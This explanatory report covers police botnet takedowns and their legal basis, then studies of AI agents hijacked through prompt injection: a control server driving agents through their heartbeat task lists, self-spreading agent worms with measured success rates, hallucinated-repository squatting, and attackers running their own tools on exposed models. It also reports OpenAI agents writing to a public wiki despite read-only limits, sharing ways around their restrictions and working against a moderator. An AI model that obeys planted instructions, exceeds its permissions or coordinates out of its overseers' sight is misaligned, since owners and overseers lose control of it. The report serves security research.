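| Emotet, 2021 | From 26 January | On 25 April, though an inactive file remained | Left to owners | Rebuilt from November 2021 |
| Qakbot, 2023 | From 25 August | Began the same day | Left to owners | Small campaign in December 2023 |
| PlugX, 2024–2025 | From September 2023, when Sekoia took over the address | Thousands of computers, but not most USB drives | Left to owners | No later count |

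The 2026 Sality operation isolated infected computers but did not remove the malware from them. Removing Sality would still have left EggJagger, a separate program that redirects cryptocurrency payments, on those computers.

Removing a program can be automated because every copy responds to the same command. Restoring a computer remotely is much harder, because an outsider would have to know what else criminals had installed on it, which of its accounts were genuine and which files its owner wanted to keep. The police operations deliberately avoided these questions. In both the Emotet and Qakbot cases, the U.S. Department of Justice said the action covered only what the botnet's operators had put on the computers, not the owners' own information.

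The work therefore falls to owners. After the Qakbot operation, CISA and the FBI advised steps such as keeping backups offline, saving copies of device settings known to be good, and checking for unfamiliar accounts. An owner who has such copies can wipe and rebuild the computer without first finding every malicious program. Stolen passwords have to be changed separately, since a criminal can use them from any computer. The FBI gave the passwords it recovered from Qakbot to Have I Been Pwned, a free website where people can check whether their details have leaked, but only the owners could change them.

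## What legal authority and cooperation did the operations need?

An uninstall command changes a computer without its owner's permission, which computer-crime laws normally forbid. Police who clean up a botnet do this to thousands of victims at once, usually before they know who the victims are and often in countries where they have no powers. Peer-list poisoning, which cuts the bots off, can raise the same problem because it also changes data on victims' machines.

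### Civil orders against Coreflood and Gameover Zeus

Coreflood recorded what people typed in order to steal their bank passwords, and by 2011 it had infected more than two million computers. It took orders from central servers. Disconnecting those servers would not have stopped the theft because, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet*, a copy that got no reply from a server kept running and collecting data. The government therefore needed permission to reply to the infected computers itself.

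The U.S. government got permission to run a substitute server for the Coreflood botnet through a civil lawsuit in Connecticut, in which it accused 13 unnamed defendants of wire fraud, bank fraud and illegal interception of communications. The court issued a temporary restraining order on 12 April 2011 and later a preliminary injunction. The injunction prohibited the defendants from using Coreflood for fraud or interception and authorised the FBI and the U.S. Marshals Service to enforce the ban with the substitute server. When an infected computer contacted the server for commands, the server sent one that made Coreflood stop running.

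Officials did not need owners' permission to disable Coreflood on infected computers, eWeek's *FBI Shuts Down Coreflood Botnet, Zombies Transmitting Financial Data* reported, but their authority was narrow. It covered only computers in the United States, and owners could opt out. The Justice Department promised not to look at anything stored on the computers. The FBI could disable the program but not uninstall it, according to CIO's *Court order cripples Coreflood botnet, says FBI*. Disabling it was still useful, because Coreflood had stayed ahead of antivirus programs by regularly fetching new versions of itself, and a disabled copy could not do that.

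The 2014 operation against Gameover Zeus also combined criminal and civil law. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Ensuring Botnets Are Not “Too Big to Investigate”* explains that police used criminal powers to seize the servers, while a civil injunction allowed them to redirect the infected computers to a server under the court's control. Companies can also seek civil orders. Microsoft has obtained them against several botnets under trademark law, the federal computer-crime statute and the All Writs Act, which lets courts issue orders they need to exercise their authority.

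### One warrant for many districts

Freeing a computer from a botnet may first require information from it, such as which version of the malware it is running, and the government might need a search warrant to get that information. Under rules that date from 1917, investigators generally had to apply for the warrant in the district where the computer was. For a nationwide botnet, that could mean filing identical applications in all 94 federal districts.

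Since 1 December 2016, an amendment to Rule 41 of the *Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure* has allowed one judge to issue a warrant for remote access to hacked computers in five or more districts. The official committee note cites creating and controlling botnets as an example of the crimes this covers. A separate provision deals with suspects who hide their location. *A Warrant to Hack* (Lerner, 2016) traces the proposal to a 2013 case in which a judge refused the FBI a warrant to hack a computer whose location was unknown. The Justice Department proposed the amendment five months later.

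Critics feared the change would allow mass hacking. The ABA Journal reported that politicians of both parties, defence lawyers and advocacy groups saw it as a threat to the Fourth Amendment, which protects people in the United States from unreasonable searches. The journal described a warrant that had let investigators reach 8,700 internet addresses in some 120 countries and had led to charges against 214 people. Some courts threw out the resulting evidence because the warrant was so broad.

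The Department replied that investigators still had to show probable cause and describe what they wanted to search, and that the amendment settled only which court could consider the request. This is correct, but the amendment also removed a practical limit on large operations by ending the need to apply to 94 courts. The botnet provision is also unusual because it covers computers that someone else has damaged, so most of the people whose machines the FBI searches are victims rather than suspects.

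The FBI had only temporarily stopped Coreflood, but it later used warrants to remove Qakbot (2023) and PlugX (2024–2025) from infected computers. Rule 41 provides for searching computers and seizing or copying data but does not mention deleting a program, so the warrants presumably treated deletion as a form of seizure. Warrants also expire, which is probably why the FBI needed nine in a row for PlugX.

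None of this gave the FBI authority over computers abroad. Sekoia respected national sovereignty by leaving the PlugX clean-up to each country's authorities, but only ten countries went ahead.

### Did German police have the power to uninstall Emotet?

The German police file, by contrast, reached Emotet's victims wherever they were. *Gefangen im Netz* (Bertram, 2022) describes the legal basis from the prosecutors' side. Emotet's servers were identified only by numeric addresses, which kept changing, so a list of servers in a court order would soon have been out of date. The prosecutors obtained what Bertram calls a "hybrid" order, which combined seizure with the use of technical tools and covered systems that investigators discovered later. They added further seizure orders and relied on an "annex" power, which the law does not spell out but officials need to use a power the law does grant.

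The prosecutors requested legal assistance from the Netherlands, Ukraine and Lithuania for servers and suspects abroad. A new Dutch law allowed police to hack into computers. The police were also lucky. According to the Dutch trade publication Computable, Emotet's operators moved two of their three main servers from Russia to the Netherlands in late September 2020, apparently for more capacity, and Dutch police were then able to break in.

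Other authorities were careful to specify who had carried out the work. As Hasherezade and Segura point out, the FBI stated in an affidavit that foreign officers, not its own agents, had replaced the malware, even though the file also ran on American computers. Europol, which had helped coordinate the January operation, told SearchSecurity that it was not involved in the uninstall.

The main objections concerned consent, sovereignty and damage. Critics in Germany argued that the BKA had probably exceeded its powers and that the operation's success did not settle the question. *Emotet reportedly uninstalls itself on April 25, 2021*, a post on a German IT blog, said that changing victims' systems might count as computer sabotage, a crime in Germany. CRM Buyer's *Cybercops Scrub Botnet Software From Millions of Computers* quotes the analyst Austin Merritt, who thought victims might worry that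 police could now look around their computers at will.

The consent objection seems the strongest. A seizure order is a natural basis for taking over a criminal's server, but a less obvious one for changing the computer of someone not suspected of a crime. On sovereignty, Bertram lists requests to only three countries, while Emotet had victims in many more. The risk of damage is harder to judge, but police code can have faults. The FBI's Qakbot file crashed on some older Windows computers.

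The uninstall looks proportionate because Emotet's bots fetched the police file themselves, the file targeted only what criminals had installed, and leaving Emotet in place would have kept a working break-in tool on the machines. But the police still needed a legal power to carry it out.

#### The German law of 2026

Germany has since written such powers into law. The Bundestag passed the law in November 2026 (*Germany reinforces cyber-attack defence*, 2026), and the upper house approved it the same month (dpa-AFX, *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu*, 2026). The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), allows the BKA and the Federal Police to redirect traffic and to read, delete or change data on computers that pose a threat, even without the owners' knowledge.

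The bill's rules for the Federal Police contain several safeguards:

- Officers must, as far as possible, restrict themselves to malware and other data connected with the attack.
- They must undo their changes afterwards if that is technically possible and does not defeat the purpose.
- They need a court order to intrude on a private computer without consent in a way that lets them collect data. The danger must be serious, but a threat to the computers of a large number of people qualifies.
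- In an emergency, senior officials can give the order themselves, but it lapses unless a court confirms it within three days.

The application to the court must identify the connection or device that police want to enter. This requirement is easier to meet for an attack from one known server than for a botnet, because police often learn a victim's address only when the infected computer contacts them. A command that deletes malware without collecting any data might not need a court order.

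*Statement by Dr. Sven Herpig*, written for the think tank interface, criticised an earlier draft because action against hacked machines in other countries could cause diplomatic or legal conflicts, and because owners who never learn of an intrusion cannot challenge it in court. Herpig wanted independent oversight and a preference for milder measures, such as a "walled garden", in which an internet provider restricts an infected customer's connection. The industry association Bitkom warned that false trails left by attackers could lead police to target uninvolved people. That danger is greater when police strike back at a suspected attacker than when they remove a known program from computers that contain it.

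In a speech to the Bundestag, the German government said that prevention was still essential but not enough by itself. In *Verfassungsrechtlicher Rahmen staatlicher Cyberabwehr* (2026), the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste) considers it unlikely that measures whose effects stay within computer networks would count as a use of force under the UN Charter. Other international rules still apply, including the ban on intervening in another state's affairs. A German statute that authorises German officers to act therefore cannot substitute for another country's consent.

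### Who tells the victims?

Even with a court order, police depended on the organisations that controlled parts of the internet. In the Sality operation, authorities in four countries each had to act against domains within their reach. Hosting companies had to deal with customers whose servers had been hacked. For Emotet, the FBI notified more than 20 American hosting providers about over 45 compromised addresses, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Many of the servers that delivered Emotet belonged to people who apparently did not know criminals were using them.

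Finding the owner of an infected home computer takes more steps. A sinkhole records an internet address and a time, but normally only the internet provider knows which customer was using it. For Emotet, Bertram describes a chain that ran from the police to national response teams, then to the providers, and then to their customers. The Shadowserver Foundation's warnings about Sality take a similar route. A warning can get lost at any step, and a customer who receives it still has to work out which device is infected. The German bill would require digital service providers to pass warnings about specific dangers on to their customers, as telecommunications companies already must.

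The best clean-up figure comes from Coreflood, whose U.S. infections fell by nearly 90 percent within weeks of the first order, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction*. The Department attributed the drop to antivirus programs catching up with the stopped copies and to owners removing Coreflood after the FBI and internet providers notified them. The notified victims included about 30 colleges or universities, 20 hospitals or health companies, five banks and three airports. One hospital network, where about 2,000 of 14,000 computers were infected, could investigate and repair the damage without fighting an ongoing theft of data.

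This does not mean that 90 percent of notified owners cleaned their computers. The Department credited them with removing Coreflood from "thousands" of machines, in a botnet of hundreds of thousands. Its graph also counted signals from infected computers, and a computer that had obeyed the stop command may have sent fewer signals. Police isolated Gameover Zeus but did not stop it, and infections fell by only 31 percent in the first six weeks. Neither figure shows how much difference a warning made, because neither operation compared notified owners with a similar group who received no warning.

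### Can companies do it without the courts?

After its operation against Glassworm in May 2026, CrowdStrike argued that precise strikes can cripple a criminal operation "without requiring years of judicial process" if they hit technical systems that the criminals cannot easily replace. Speed is an advantage because delay gives an operator more time to find new victims. Police worked on Sality for about nine years before the takedown.

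Glassworm was a favourable case, though, because one of its channels ran through Google Calendar and Google was a partner in the operation. A company can usually remove abusive content from its own service under its terms of use, but it has no such rights over a victim's computer or another firm's servers. CrowdStrike says that decisive action combines private intelligence with law-enforcement authority and the cooperation of technology companies. Three months later, CrowdStrike needed police in several countries to deal with Sality's domains.

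Carnegie Endowment (2024) adds that companies are often the first to detect a threat, but few except the largest can afford to disrupt criminals continuously, and their lawyers worry about liability if a hasty fix or police software causes damage. The Coreflood court order addressed some of these concerns by limiting what the FBI could do and letting owners of infected computers opt out. In a private operation, no judge sets such limits unless the company goes to court, as Microsoft has done.

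It is also unclear whether courts cause most of the delay. The U.S. Department of Justice says that botnet operations often take months or longer to plan, and much of that work, such as reverse-engineering the malware and finding the servers, is necessary with or without a judge. The effects of a quick takedown may also not last. About two weeks after the Glassworm takedown, very similar malware appeared. Tom Uren, a former Australian defence official cited by Herpig, compares even very effective takedowns to speed bumps because they slow attackers without stopping them.

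### Operators beyond reach

When an operator's home state refused to help, investigators could still seize servers in other countries, redirect bots and sometimes remove malware, but they could not search the operator's home, take the computer that held the signing keys or make an arrest in that state. Ukraine cooperated in the Emotet case, so investigators could search the premises of a suspect and two witnesses and question all three.

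Russia has been the main obstacle. heise online's *BKA cybercrime situation* quotes the BKA's president, Holger Münch, as saying that all 20 people wanted after the Endgame 2.0 takedowns were in Russia. Some malware is also written to avoid attention from local police. Glassworm shut itself down if a computer's settings suggested it was in Russia or another former Soviet state, so police there would have had few victims to investigate.

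The BKA now combines prosecution with seizing criminals' money, disabling their infrastructure and publishing their names to damage their standing with other criminals. It has disabled infrastructure several times a year since the Emotet takedown. An arrest may become possible if a suspect travels, as when Spanish police arrested Kelihos's operator, Peter Levashov, in Barcelona.

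## Have AI agents already been hijacked and placed under common command?

In the laboratory, one researcher has hijacked several kinds of AI agent and directed them from a single server, and two research teams have made malicious text spread from agent to agent. Outside the laboratory, attackers have taken over other people's language models and run groups of their own agents, but there seems to be no public report of anyone commanding a group of hijacked agents.

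News reports can use the same term, "hijacked AI", for a borrowed model, a compromised server or an agent that obeys a stranger. Whether a case is comparable to a botnet depends on who owned the agents, whether the agents spread the infection themselves, and who gave the orders.

### Agent Commander

In March 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger gave the demonstration most like an early botnet. *Agent Commander*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes a control server that hijacked agents contact for new tasks. Rehberger writes the tasks in ordinary language, and each agent works out the steps. In one test, he asked an OpenClaw agent to open an Outlook inbox, take a screenshot and upload it to the server.

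He hijacked three assistants: Kimi Claw through a document it analysed, OpenClaw through an email it received, and NanoClaw through a website it visited. The email attack worked without any action by the user.

The injected text had to make the agent keep returning to Rehberger's server. OpenClaw has a "heartbeat", a list of routine jobs it runs every 30 minutes by default, and the text added a visit to the server. NanoClaw has no heartbeat, so the text created a scheduled task instead. Gameover Zeus bots also made contact every 30 minutes, but with one another. Heartbeats suit an attacker because owners often run them on cheaper, weaker models and because an agent can complete them without notifying its owner.

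Rehberger controlled the hijacked agents less reliably than an operator controls ordinary bots. Some agents carried out only part of their instructions, and one stopped following the heartbeat instructions entirely. Another detected the planted entry while summarising its notes for the day. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was better at catching the attacks, though after some testing Rehberger found reliable ways past it. He expects attackers to lose some control over what their agents do.

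Rehberger infected each agent himself and sent all the orders through one server. Disconnecting that server would cut him off from the agents, as happened to Srizbi's operators. He reports no success rates on Embrace The Red, so his work shows that such a network is possible but not how many agents an attacker could expect to control.

### AgentWorm

In other experiments the agents spread the infection themselves. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, attacked OpenClaw agents that shared a chat. The attack had three phases:

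- **Persistence.** An infected agent persuades another agent to copy malicious instructions into its own configuration file.
- **Execution.** When the second agent next starts, it loads the file and carries out the instructions as if its owner had written them.
- **Propagation.** The instructions include a rule to pass them on, so the agent does this when it next replies or acts in a shared chat.

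In one recorded run, an infected agent welcomed a newcomer to the chat and suggested some setup steps. The newcomer treated the message as a legitimate instruction and adopted the steps. Within two minutes, it was giving the same advice to the next arrival.

Zhang and colleagues ran several agents on one computer, with a program that imitated the chat channels. The infected agent tried to infect the others by sharing a link to a web page that held the instructions, recommending a malicious "skill" (an add-on from OpenClaw's marketplace), or typing the instructions into the chat. The harmful task was to collect information about the computer, waste its resources, or fetch further orders from a web address. They tested five language models and ran 50 trials of each combination of model, route and task, for a total of 2,250.

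The researchers infected the first agent with a script and then left the agents alone, with up to three attempts of eight turns each. A trial counted as a success only if all three phases worked.

| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
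| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

Success depended heavily on the model, except for attacks through skills, which worked well against four of the five models. The skill figures may be too high because the researchers installed the skill packages beforehand, which may have skipped the step of getting an agent to accept one.

The attack succeeded more often when it was repeated. Its success rate against DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 54 percent on the first attempt to 78 percent within three attempts, and against Kimi-K2.5 it rose from 22 to 40 percent. An agent that usually refuses could therefore still be at risk in a chat with many infected members, since each of them can try again.

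Once the instructions were in the configuration file, they remained there after five restarts in all 90 trials that checked this. The agents carried out the harmful task after 78 to 90 percent of restarts, depending on the route. Some agents passed on the infection without doing the harmful task. With Kimi-K2.5, the instructions reached the configuration file in 65 percent of trials, and the agent passed them on in 55 percent but carried out the task in 48 percent.

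#### How well the text survived copying

A computer worm copies its code exactly, but a language model may rephrase the text it passes on. Zhang and colleagues tested how this affects an infection's spread through chains of agents up to five steps long, using 30 chains for each route. The infection travelled an average of 4.8 steps through skills, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through direct messages. Agents weakened the wording of the direct messages as they rewrote them, so a coordinator's directive could end up as a suggestion from a peer.

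Text spread through skills and web pages avoided this decay because the agents passed on only a pointer to a fixed file. But if the marketplace deleted the skill, or a hosting company took down the page, the next agent would find nothing there. Direct messages have no such file to remove, but the text decayed fastest when it spread that way. Botnet authors never faced this choice, because bots could pass exact copies of a signed file to one another.

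#### From a few agents to 40,000

Zhang and colleagues also calculated how far the worm might spread among the roughly 40,000 OpenClaw agents active in April 2026. If each infected agent meets *k* others per round and infects each with probability *p*, it infects *kp* new agents per round at first. With five contacts per round, that is 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 new infections for MiniMax-M2.5 and 5 × 0.40 = 2 for Kimi-K2.5.

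Owners meanwhile clean a share γ of the infected agents in each round, and a cleaned agent can catch the worm again. In the long run, the share of agents that are infected settles at

1 − ln(1/(1 − γ)) / ln(1 + *kp*).

For Kimi-K2.5, if owners clean 5 percent of infected agents per round, this is 1 − 0.051/1.099, or about 95 percent. If they clean half, it is 1 − 0.693/1.099, or 37 percent. The number of contacts also matters. With one contact per round and the average success rate of 63 percent, cleaning half would end the outbreak, because ln(1.63) is 0.489, less than 0.693.

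This forecast is poor because it assumes that every agent has the same weaknesses and keeps meeting others at the same rate. Real chats also contain many unrelated messages, and people who might notice a strange request. Zhang and colleagues expect the worm to spread more slowly and succeed less often in real chats than in their tests.

The researchers also tested Hermes Agent, a separately developed product, to check whether the weakness was peculiar to OpenClaw. A security scanner blocked the original versions of the attack every time. After the researchers adapted the attack, it succeeded in 57 percent of 60 trials with MiniMax-M2.5, compared with 91 percent for the skill route on OpenClaw.

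### A worm that crossed between products

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, tested whether a worm could cross from one agent product to another without such adaptation. They used three open-source products, whose names they withheld to give the developers time to fix the flaws. Their software first searched each product's source code for places where an agent saves text and later reads it back, and found 31.

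Of these, 26 feed the text into the part of the model's input that normally holds the user's request, and five feed it into the background instructions. Agents followed the planted text more often when it was placed with the user's request. Zha and Wang suggest that training teaches models to treat the user's words as commands, and that text just before the model's reply has more influence.

They also tried to keep the texts from losing their effect as agents passed them on. One language model wrote candidate texts, a second summarised and paraphrased them as a chain of agents might, and a third judged whether the result would still work. The texts chosen this way kept more of their intended effect than ordinary ones, although heavy compression still damaged the exact wording.

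In each product, a single message then infected a chain of three agents. Another chain of three crossed from one product to another through a shared messaging channel. Nobody had to do anything after the first message, because each agent's scheduled check of its own files triggered the next step. Zha and Wang write that a worm could reach every connected agent within minutes if these checks were frequent. If they ran every half hour, as OpenClaw's do, a chain of three could take up to an hour.

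An infected agent with few permissions could also get a more powerful agent to run commands by sending it a message, so the attacker never had to contact the second agent directly.

Zha and Wang provide less evidence on models than there is for AgentWorm. They report that GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash complied every time, but both are small, older models, and they plan to publish the detailed measurements in a later version. AgentWorm's range of 40 to 84 percent makes it unlikely that every model would comply every time.

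A third laboratory worm, from June 2026, differs from these two because the AI is part of the malware, and it infects devices rather than somebody's AI agents. Page (2026), in *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, describes how it spreads between devices without human guidance by using AI to make decisions that human hackers usually make.

### Names that language models invent

An attacker who wants to hijack thousands of agents may not know where to send the malicious text. *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, the July 2026 study of agents as a way into computers, describes how the agents could come to the attacker instead.

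People often ask a coding assistant to download a project from GitHub without saying which account publishes it, so the language model has to fill it in. Models invented the account name for 92 percent of the recent, popular projects in the study, and different models often invented the same one. An attacker can find out which false names are common, register one, and place instructions for the assistant there. The researchers call this attack HalluSquatting, after the "hallucinations" of language models and squatting on misspelled web addresses. The attack also works with skills.

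They tested nine products. Against the coding tools, the attack succeeded in 20 to 65 percent of attempts, with 20 attempts per setup. In one setup with Cursor, for example, the assistant fetched the planted project in 7 of 20 attempts and ran the planted code in 5 of those, a success rate of 25 percent. The attack succeeded more often against the personal assistants OpenClaw, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, in 40 to 100 percent of attempts, with 10 attempts per setup.

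These figures apply only after a user has asked for one of the projects or skills the attacker chose to imitate. They are little help in estimating what share of all agents an attacker could reach, although popular projects would attract many requests.

The researchers had a conventional botnet in mind, in which agents would install the malware but not infect one another, and they did not build it. Criminals already do something similar. According to Embrace The Red, they have made extensive use of malicious skills to install malware.

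### Attacks on exposed models

In most of the real incidents, attackers want computing power without paying for it. They look for language models that their owners have left open to the internet, a practice security researchers call LLMjacking. The security company Sysdig cites a count of about 175,000 exposed installations of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machines, in more than 130 countries.

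At first, attackers mainly wanted to make money from the access. The news site Techzine reports that Pillar Security's honeypots (decoy systems that record attacks) logged 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, in a campaign the company's researchers named Operation Bizarre Bazaar. Three connected groups or individuals took part in finding exposed services, testing them and profiting from them.

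Attackers then began to run their own hacking agents on other people's models. On 19 March 2026, the research team Zenity Labs saw somebody connect to an Ollama installation and supply more than 150 hacking tools for the model to use. In another attempt, repeated commands to try again suggested that a person was directing the attack live. On 12 June, Sysdig saw an attacker use an exposed model to control an automated hacking tool.

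#### The agent reported in October 2026

The most elaborate example came from Symantec's Threat Hunter Team, which published its findings on 21 October. The team had set up a honeypot that looked like an unprotected AI service. That summer an attacker's agent sent it a full set of instructions, apparently mistaking it for a free model (Poireault, 2026, *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*).

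The instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval. They came with about 74 tools for scanning the internet, breaking into websites, stealing databases and passwords, and managing botnets. They also described password theft as legitimate development work to get past the safety controls of commercial models. A separate request contained a hidden script for mining the cryptocurrency Monero.

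The honeypot did not run any of these tools, so the instructions show what the attacker intended rather than what the agent achieved. The 100,000 figure is a limit, and nobody has published a count of victims. The honeypot's total of more than 127,000 requests covers all its visitors, not just this agent.

Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*, and Poireault both describe an attacker's agent that took over exposed models. The agent used those models for reasoning and its own tools for scanning and break-ins. A model on its own responds to whoever sends it text, and usually has no access to its owner's email or files. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode'*, wrote that the agent was "recruiting other agents" for cryptocurrency mining, which would make it a botnet of agents, but the other accounts do not support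 this.

The agent also looked for servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools and data. An attacker who controlled such a server might be able to reach whatever the owner's agents can, but Poireault mentions these servers only as another source of free computing power.

The operator was clearly in charge. According to the Symantec researchers, an operator can give the model a goal and let it work.

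#### Servers that happen to run AI

Some attackers broke into AI systems as they would any other server, without needing to give an agent orders. Microsoft (2026) describes an intruder who altered RAGFlow, which connects language models to documents, so that it captured the owner's passwords for model providers as the owner entered them. In another case, the intruder installed a cryptocurrency miner through Kestra, which automates workflows.

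Cyber Security News' *Hackers Target AI Infrastructure With RCE, Prompt Injection and API Key Theft* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz ran honeypots, or decoy systems, imitating AI services for 90 days. Some attackers combined flaws in the servers with instructions meant to make agents run commands and look for access keys. Criminals are therefore trying to hijack agents, but attacks on decoys don't show that anyone has gained lasting control of a real agent or brought several under one command.

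### BOSSAI

Agents worked together under one person's command in a campaign that the security company Acronis reported on 4 November 2026. According to Acronis' *BOSSAI*, an operator in Taiwan built a network of 12 agents with partly overlapping roles. Some maintained the infrastructure, while others searched for weaknesses and attacked. They targeted hundreds of organisations in eleven countries, and Acronis confirmed break-ins at universities and emergency services in which medical and personal data were stolen.

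All 12 agents belonged to the operator. They did not hijack other agents, and there were few enough of them for one person to build and equip.

The operator had trouble controlling even these agents. Commercial models helped build the infrastructure but repeatedly refused to look for weaknesses or exploit them, and Chinese open models responded with lectures about the law. The operator switched to "abliterated" models, which have been altered so that they no longer refuse requests. These models ran on the operator's own equipment, were less capable, and made many mistakes. They were also instructed not to bother the operator, and they skipped a Honduran military base because they classified it as outside their task.

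Hijacked agents might cause an attacker similar problems. Many run on commercial models, which could refuse an openly criminal order, so the attacker would have to disguise it, as in the instructions Symantec captured. Rehberger's agents also obeyed only in part. An operator can give orders in plain language without programming, but cannot be sure how the agent will respond.

### OpenAI's agents on a German wiki

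The clearest case of AI agents cooperating without orders to do so involved agents that nobody had hijacked. Researchers found about 18,000 posts that AI agents had left on public websites, mainly an almost abandoned German wiki, and published them in September 2026. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, and Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that the company acknowledged this.

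According to the reconstruction in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, OpenAI had given the agents timed research questions and allowed them to read the internet but not write to it. The agents found a way to write anyway and made their first successful edit to the wiki on 24 May. From 16 June they used it heavily to share answers and ways around their restrictions. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports about 13,000 edits in a week. When a moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, an agent made a backup whose name began with ZZZ. Apart from a few edits in early July, the activity stopped abruptly on 22 June, probably because OpenAI intervened.

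OpenAI's agents also attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. The wiki's discoverers think these agents were probably a separate group, and put their number at about 700. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* says that roughly 1,200 agents divided up the work, but that figure may include agents that did not take part in the attack.

The wiki agents were more flexible than Code-Red's copies because they exchanged information and responded to the moderator. But they all worked for one company, which had set their tasks and could presumably switch them off, whereas hijacked agents would have many different owners.

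### Did hijacked agents relay orders?

| Case | Setting | Whose agents | How infection spread | Source of orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Commander | Laboratory | Hijacked | Researcher infected each agent | Researcher, through one server |
| AgentWorm | Laboratory | Hijacked | From agent to agent | The original text, or the attacker's web address |
| Zha and Wang's worm | Laboratory | Hijacked | From agent to agent, including between products | The original text |
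| HalluSquatting | Laboratory | Hijacked | Agents fetched planted projects or skills | The planted text |
| Agent found by Symantec | Honeypot | Attacker's own, on other people's models | Attacker's tools break into computers | Attacker sets the goal |
| BOSSAI | Real attacks | Attacker's own | No spread between agents | One operator |
| Wiki agents | Real, unintended | OpenAI's own | No infection | OpenAI set the tasks, but nobody ordered the cooperation |

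In both worm studies, hijacked agents passed on the instructions that had infected them, which could include a harmful task. The operator of Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet, could also keep sending new orders to bots that were already infected. Neither worm study sent a second order through infected agents.

AgentWorm's attacker could change the orders only by editing a web page that every infected agent visited, so the network still depended on a central server. A later order could in principle travel through the chat as the first one did, but it would decay in the same way. The published designs also give agents no way to check who wrote an order, whereas Sality's bots could check the operator's signature.

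After the first message, both worms spread from agent to agent with no further help from the researchers. They were leaderless only in the way that Code-Red was, because they followed a plan written in advance. The infected agents improvised somewhat to persuade reluctant neighbours, but they did not jointly choose a target or change the plan.

The lack of a reported real-world case is only weak evidence that none has occurred. Many of the incidents came to light through honeypots that imitate exposed models and servers, which attract attackers looking for those targets. Such honeypots would not catch an email that hijacks an assistant on somebody's home computer, where the only trace might be a few extra lines in a list of routine jobs.

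## Could hijacked agents act together with no controller?

Members of a network can act together without a controller by following the same fixed instructions or by jointly choosing new goals and tactics as they go. Several botnets kept following old instructions for years after losing their operators, and hijacked agents could probably do the same. It is rarer for members to choose goals and tactics jointly. OpenAI's agents did so in July 2026, but they belonged to one company and nobody had hijacked them.

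### Mozi after the arrests

Mozi infected home routers, digital cameras and similar devices, often by trying weak or default passwords. It appeared in September 2019 and used BitTorrent's distributed index, much as Storm had used Overnet's. The Record reports that it infected more than 1.5 million devices in total. According to Dark Reading's *Somebody Just Killed the Mozi Botnet*, IBM's security researchers attributed 90 percent of the world's botnet traffic to Mozi between late 2019 and mid-2020.

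Chinese police arrested Mozi's operators in June 2021. The Hacker News' *Chinese Authorities Arrest Hackers Behind Mozi IoT Botnet Attacks* (2021) reported that Netlab, the research division of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, disclosed the arrests about two months later. By then nobody had updated Mozi for some time, but it was still infecting new devices every day. Infected devices looked for others to infect without being ordered to, and the network could keep running after losing many of them. Netlab told The Record that it expected Mozi to shrink gradually but survive for a long time.

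Two years later it was still spreading. OODA Loop reports thousands of new infections a day until August 2023, and the security company ESET tracked more than 200,000 different bots that year. A network like this shrinks only if owners clean or discard devices faster than the remaining bots infect new ones, and few people check a router or a camera for malware.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Mysterious Kill Switch Shuts Down Mozi IoT Botnet* dates Mozi's abrupt collapse to 8 August 2023 in India and 16 August in China. On 27 September, ESET's researchers found the cause, a message that made the bots install a stripped-down version of Mozi. The new version still started up with the device and configured its firewall, but it had no networking functions, so it could not spread or receive orders.

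The sender had signed the update with Mozi's private key. ESET's *Infamous IoT botnet Mozi taken down via a kill switch* (2023) names two possible senders, the botnet's creator or Chinese police, who may have had the creator's willing or forced help. The shutdown reached the two countries a week apart, which suggests to ESET that it was planned. It did not reach every device, and Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen found infected devices still exchanging messages and spreading Mozi.

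Mozi apparently ran for two years with nobody directing it, but whoever held its private key could have retaken command at any time. Someone eventually did, and used a single signed update to disable most of the network.

Other malware can outlive its operators, as Mozi did. The researcher Daniel Smith told The Record that most botnets of household devices contain self-spreading parts that can survive an arrest or the loss of the control servers. The PlugX worm also kept copying itself to USB drives while its control address was unused. None of these accounts describes the bots choosing a new target or finding a new way to break in, and the bots could only repeat what they had been programmed to do.

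### Fixed goals and flexible methods

The text that hijacks an AI agent could give it a goal, such as keeping a particular website offline, and leave the method to the agent. Thousands of agents could pursue that goal without exchanging messages. They would still be following fixed instructions, but they could adapt in ways that Mozi's bots could not.

The ability to reason also makes hijacked agents less uniform. An agent may refuse, report the odd instruction to its owner, or understand the goal differently from other agents. If the planted text is vague about the target, each agent might choose a different one. To concentrate on a single target, they would have to discuss it or arrive at the same choice independently.

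### How agents settle on a shared convention

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether a group can reach a common choice when no member is trying to lead it. In the main experiment, 24 copies of one language model played a naming game. The researchers' software repeatedly picked two agents at random and asked each to choose a name from a list of ten letters. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points; otherwise, both lost 50. Each agent could see the results of its last five games, but its instructions did not mention the larger group.

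At first the agents rarely matched. Then one letter became more common, until every agent gave it. Three of the four models tested reached this point within 15 rounds of play across the group, and the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 agents converged at about the same speed.

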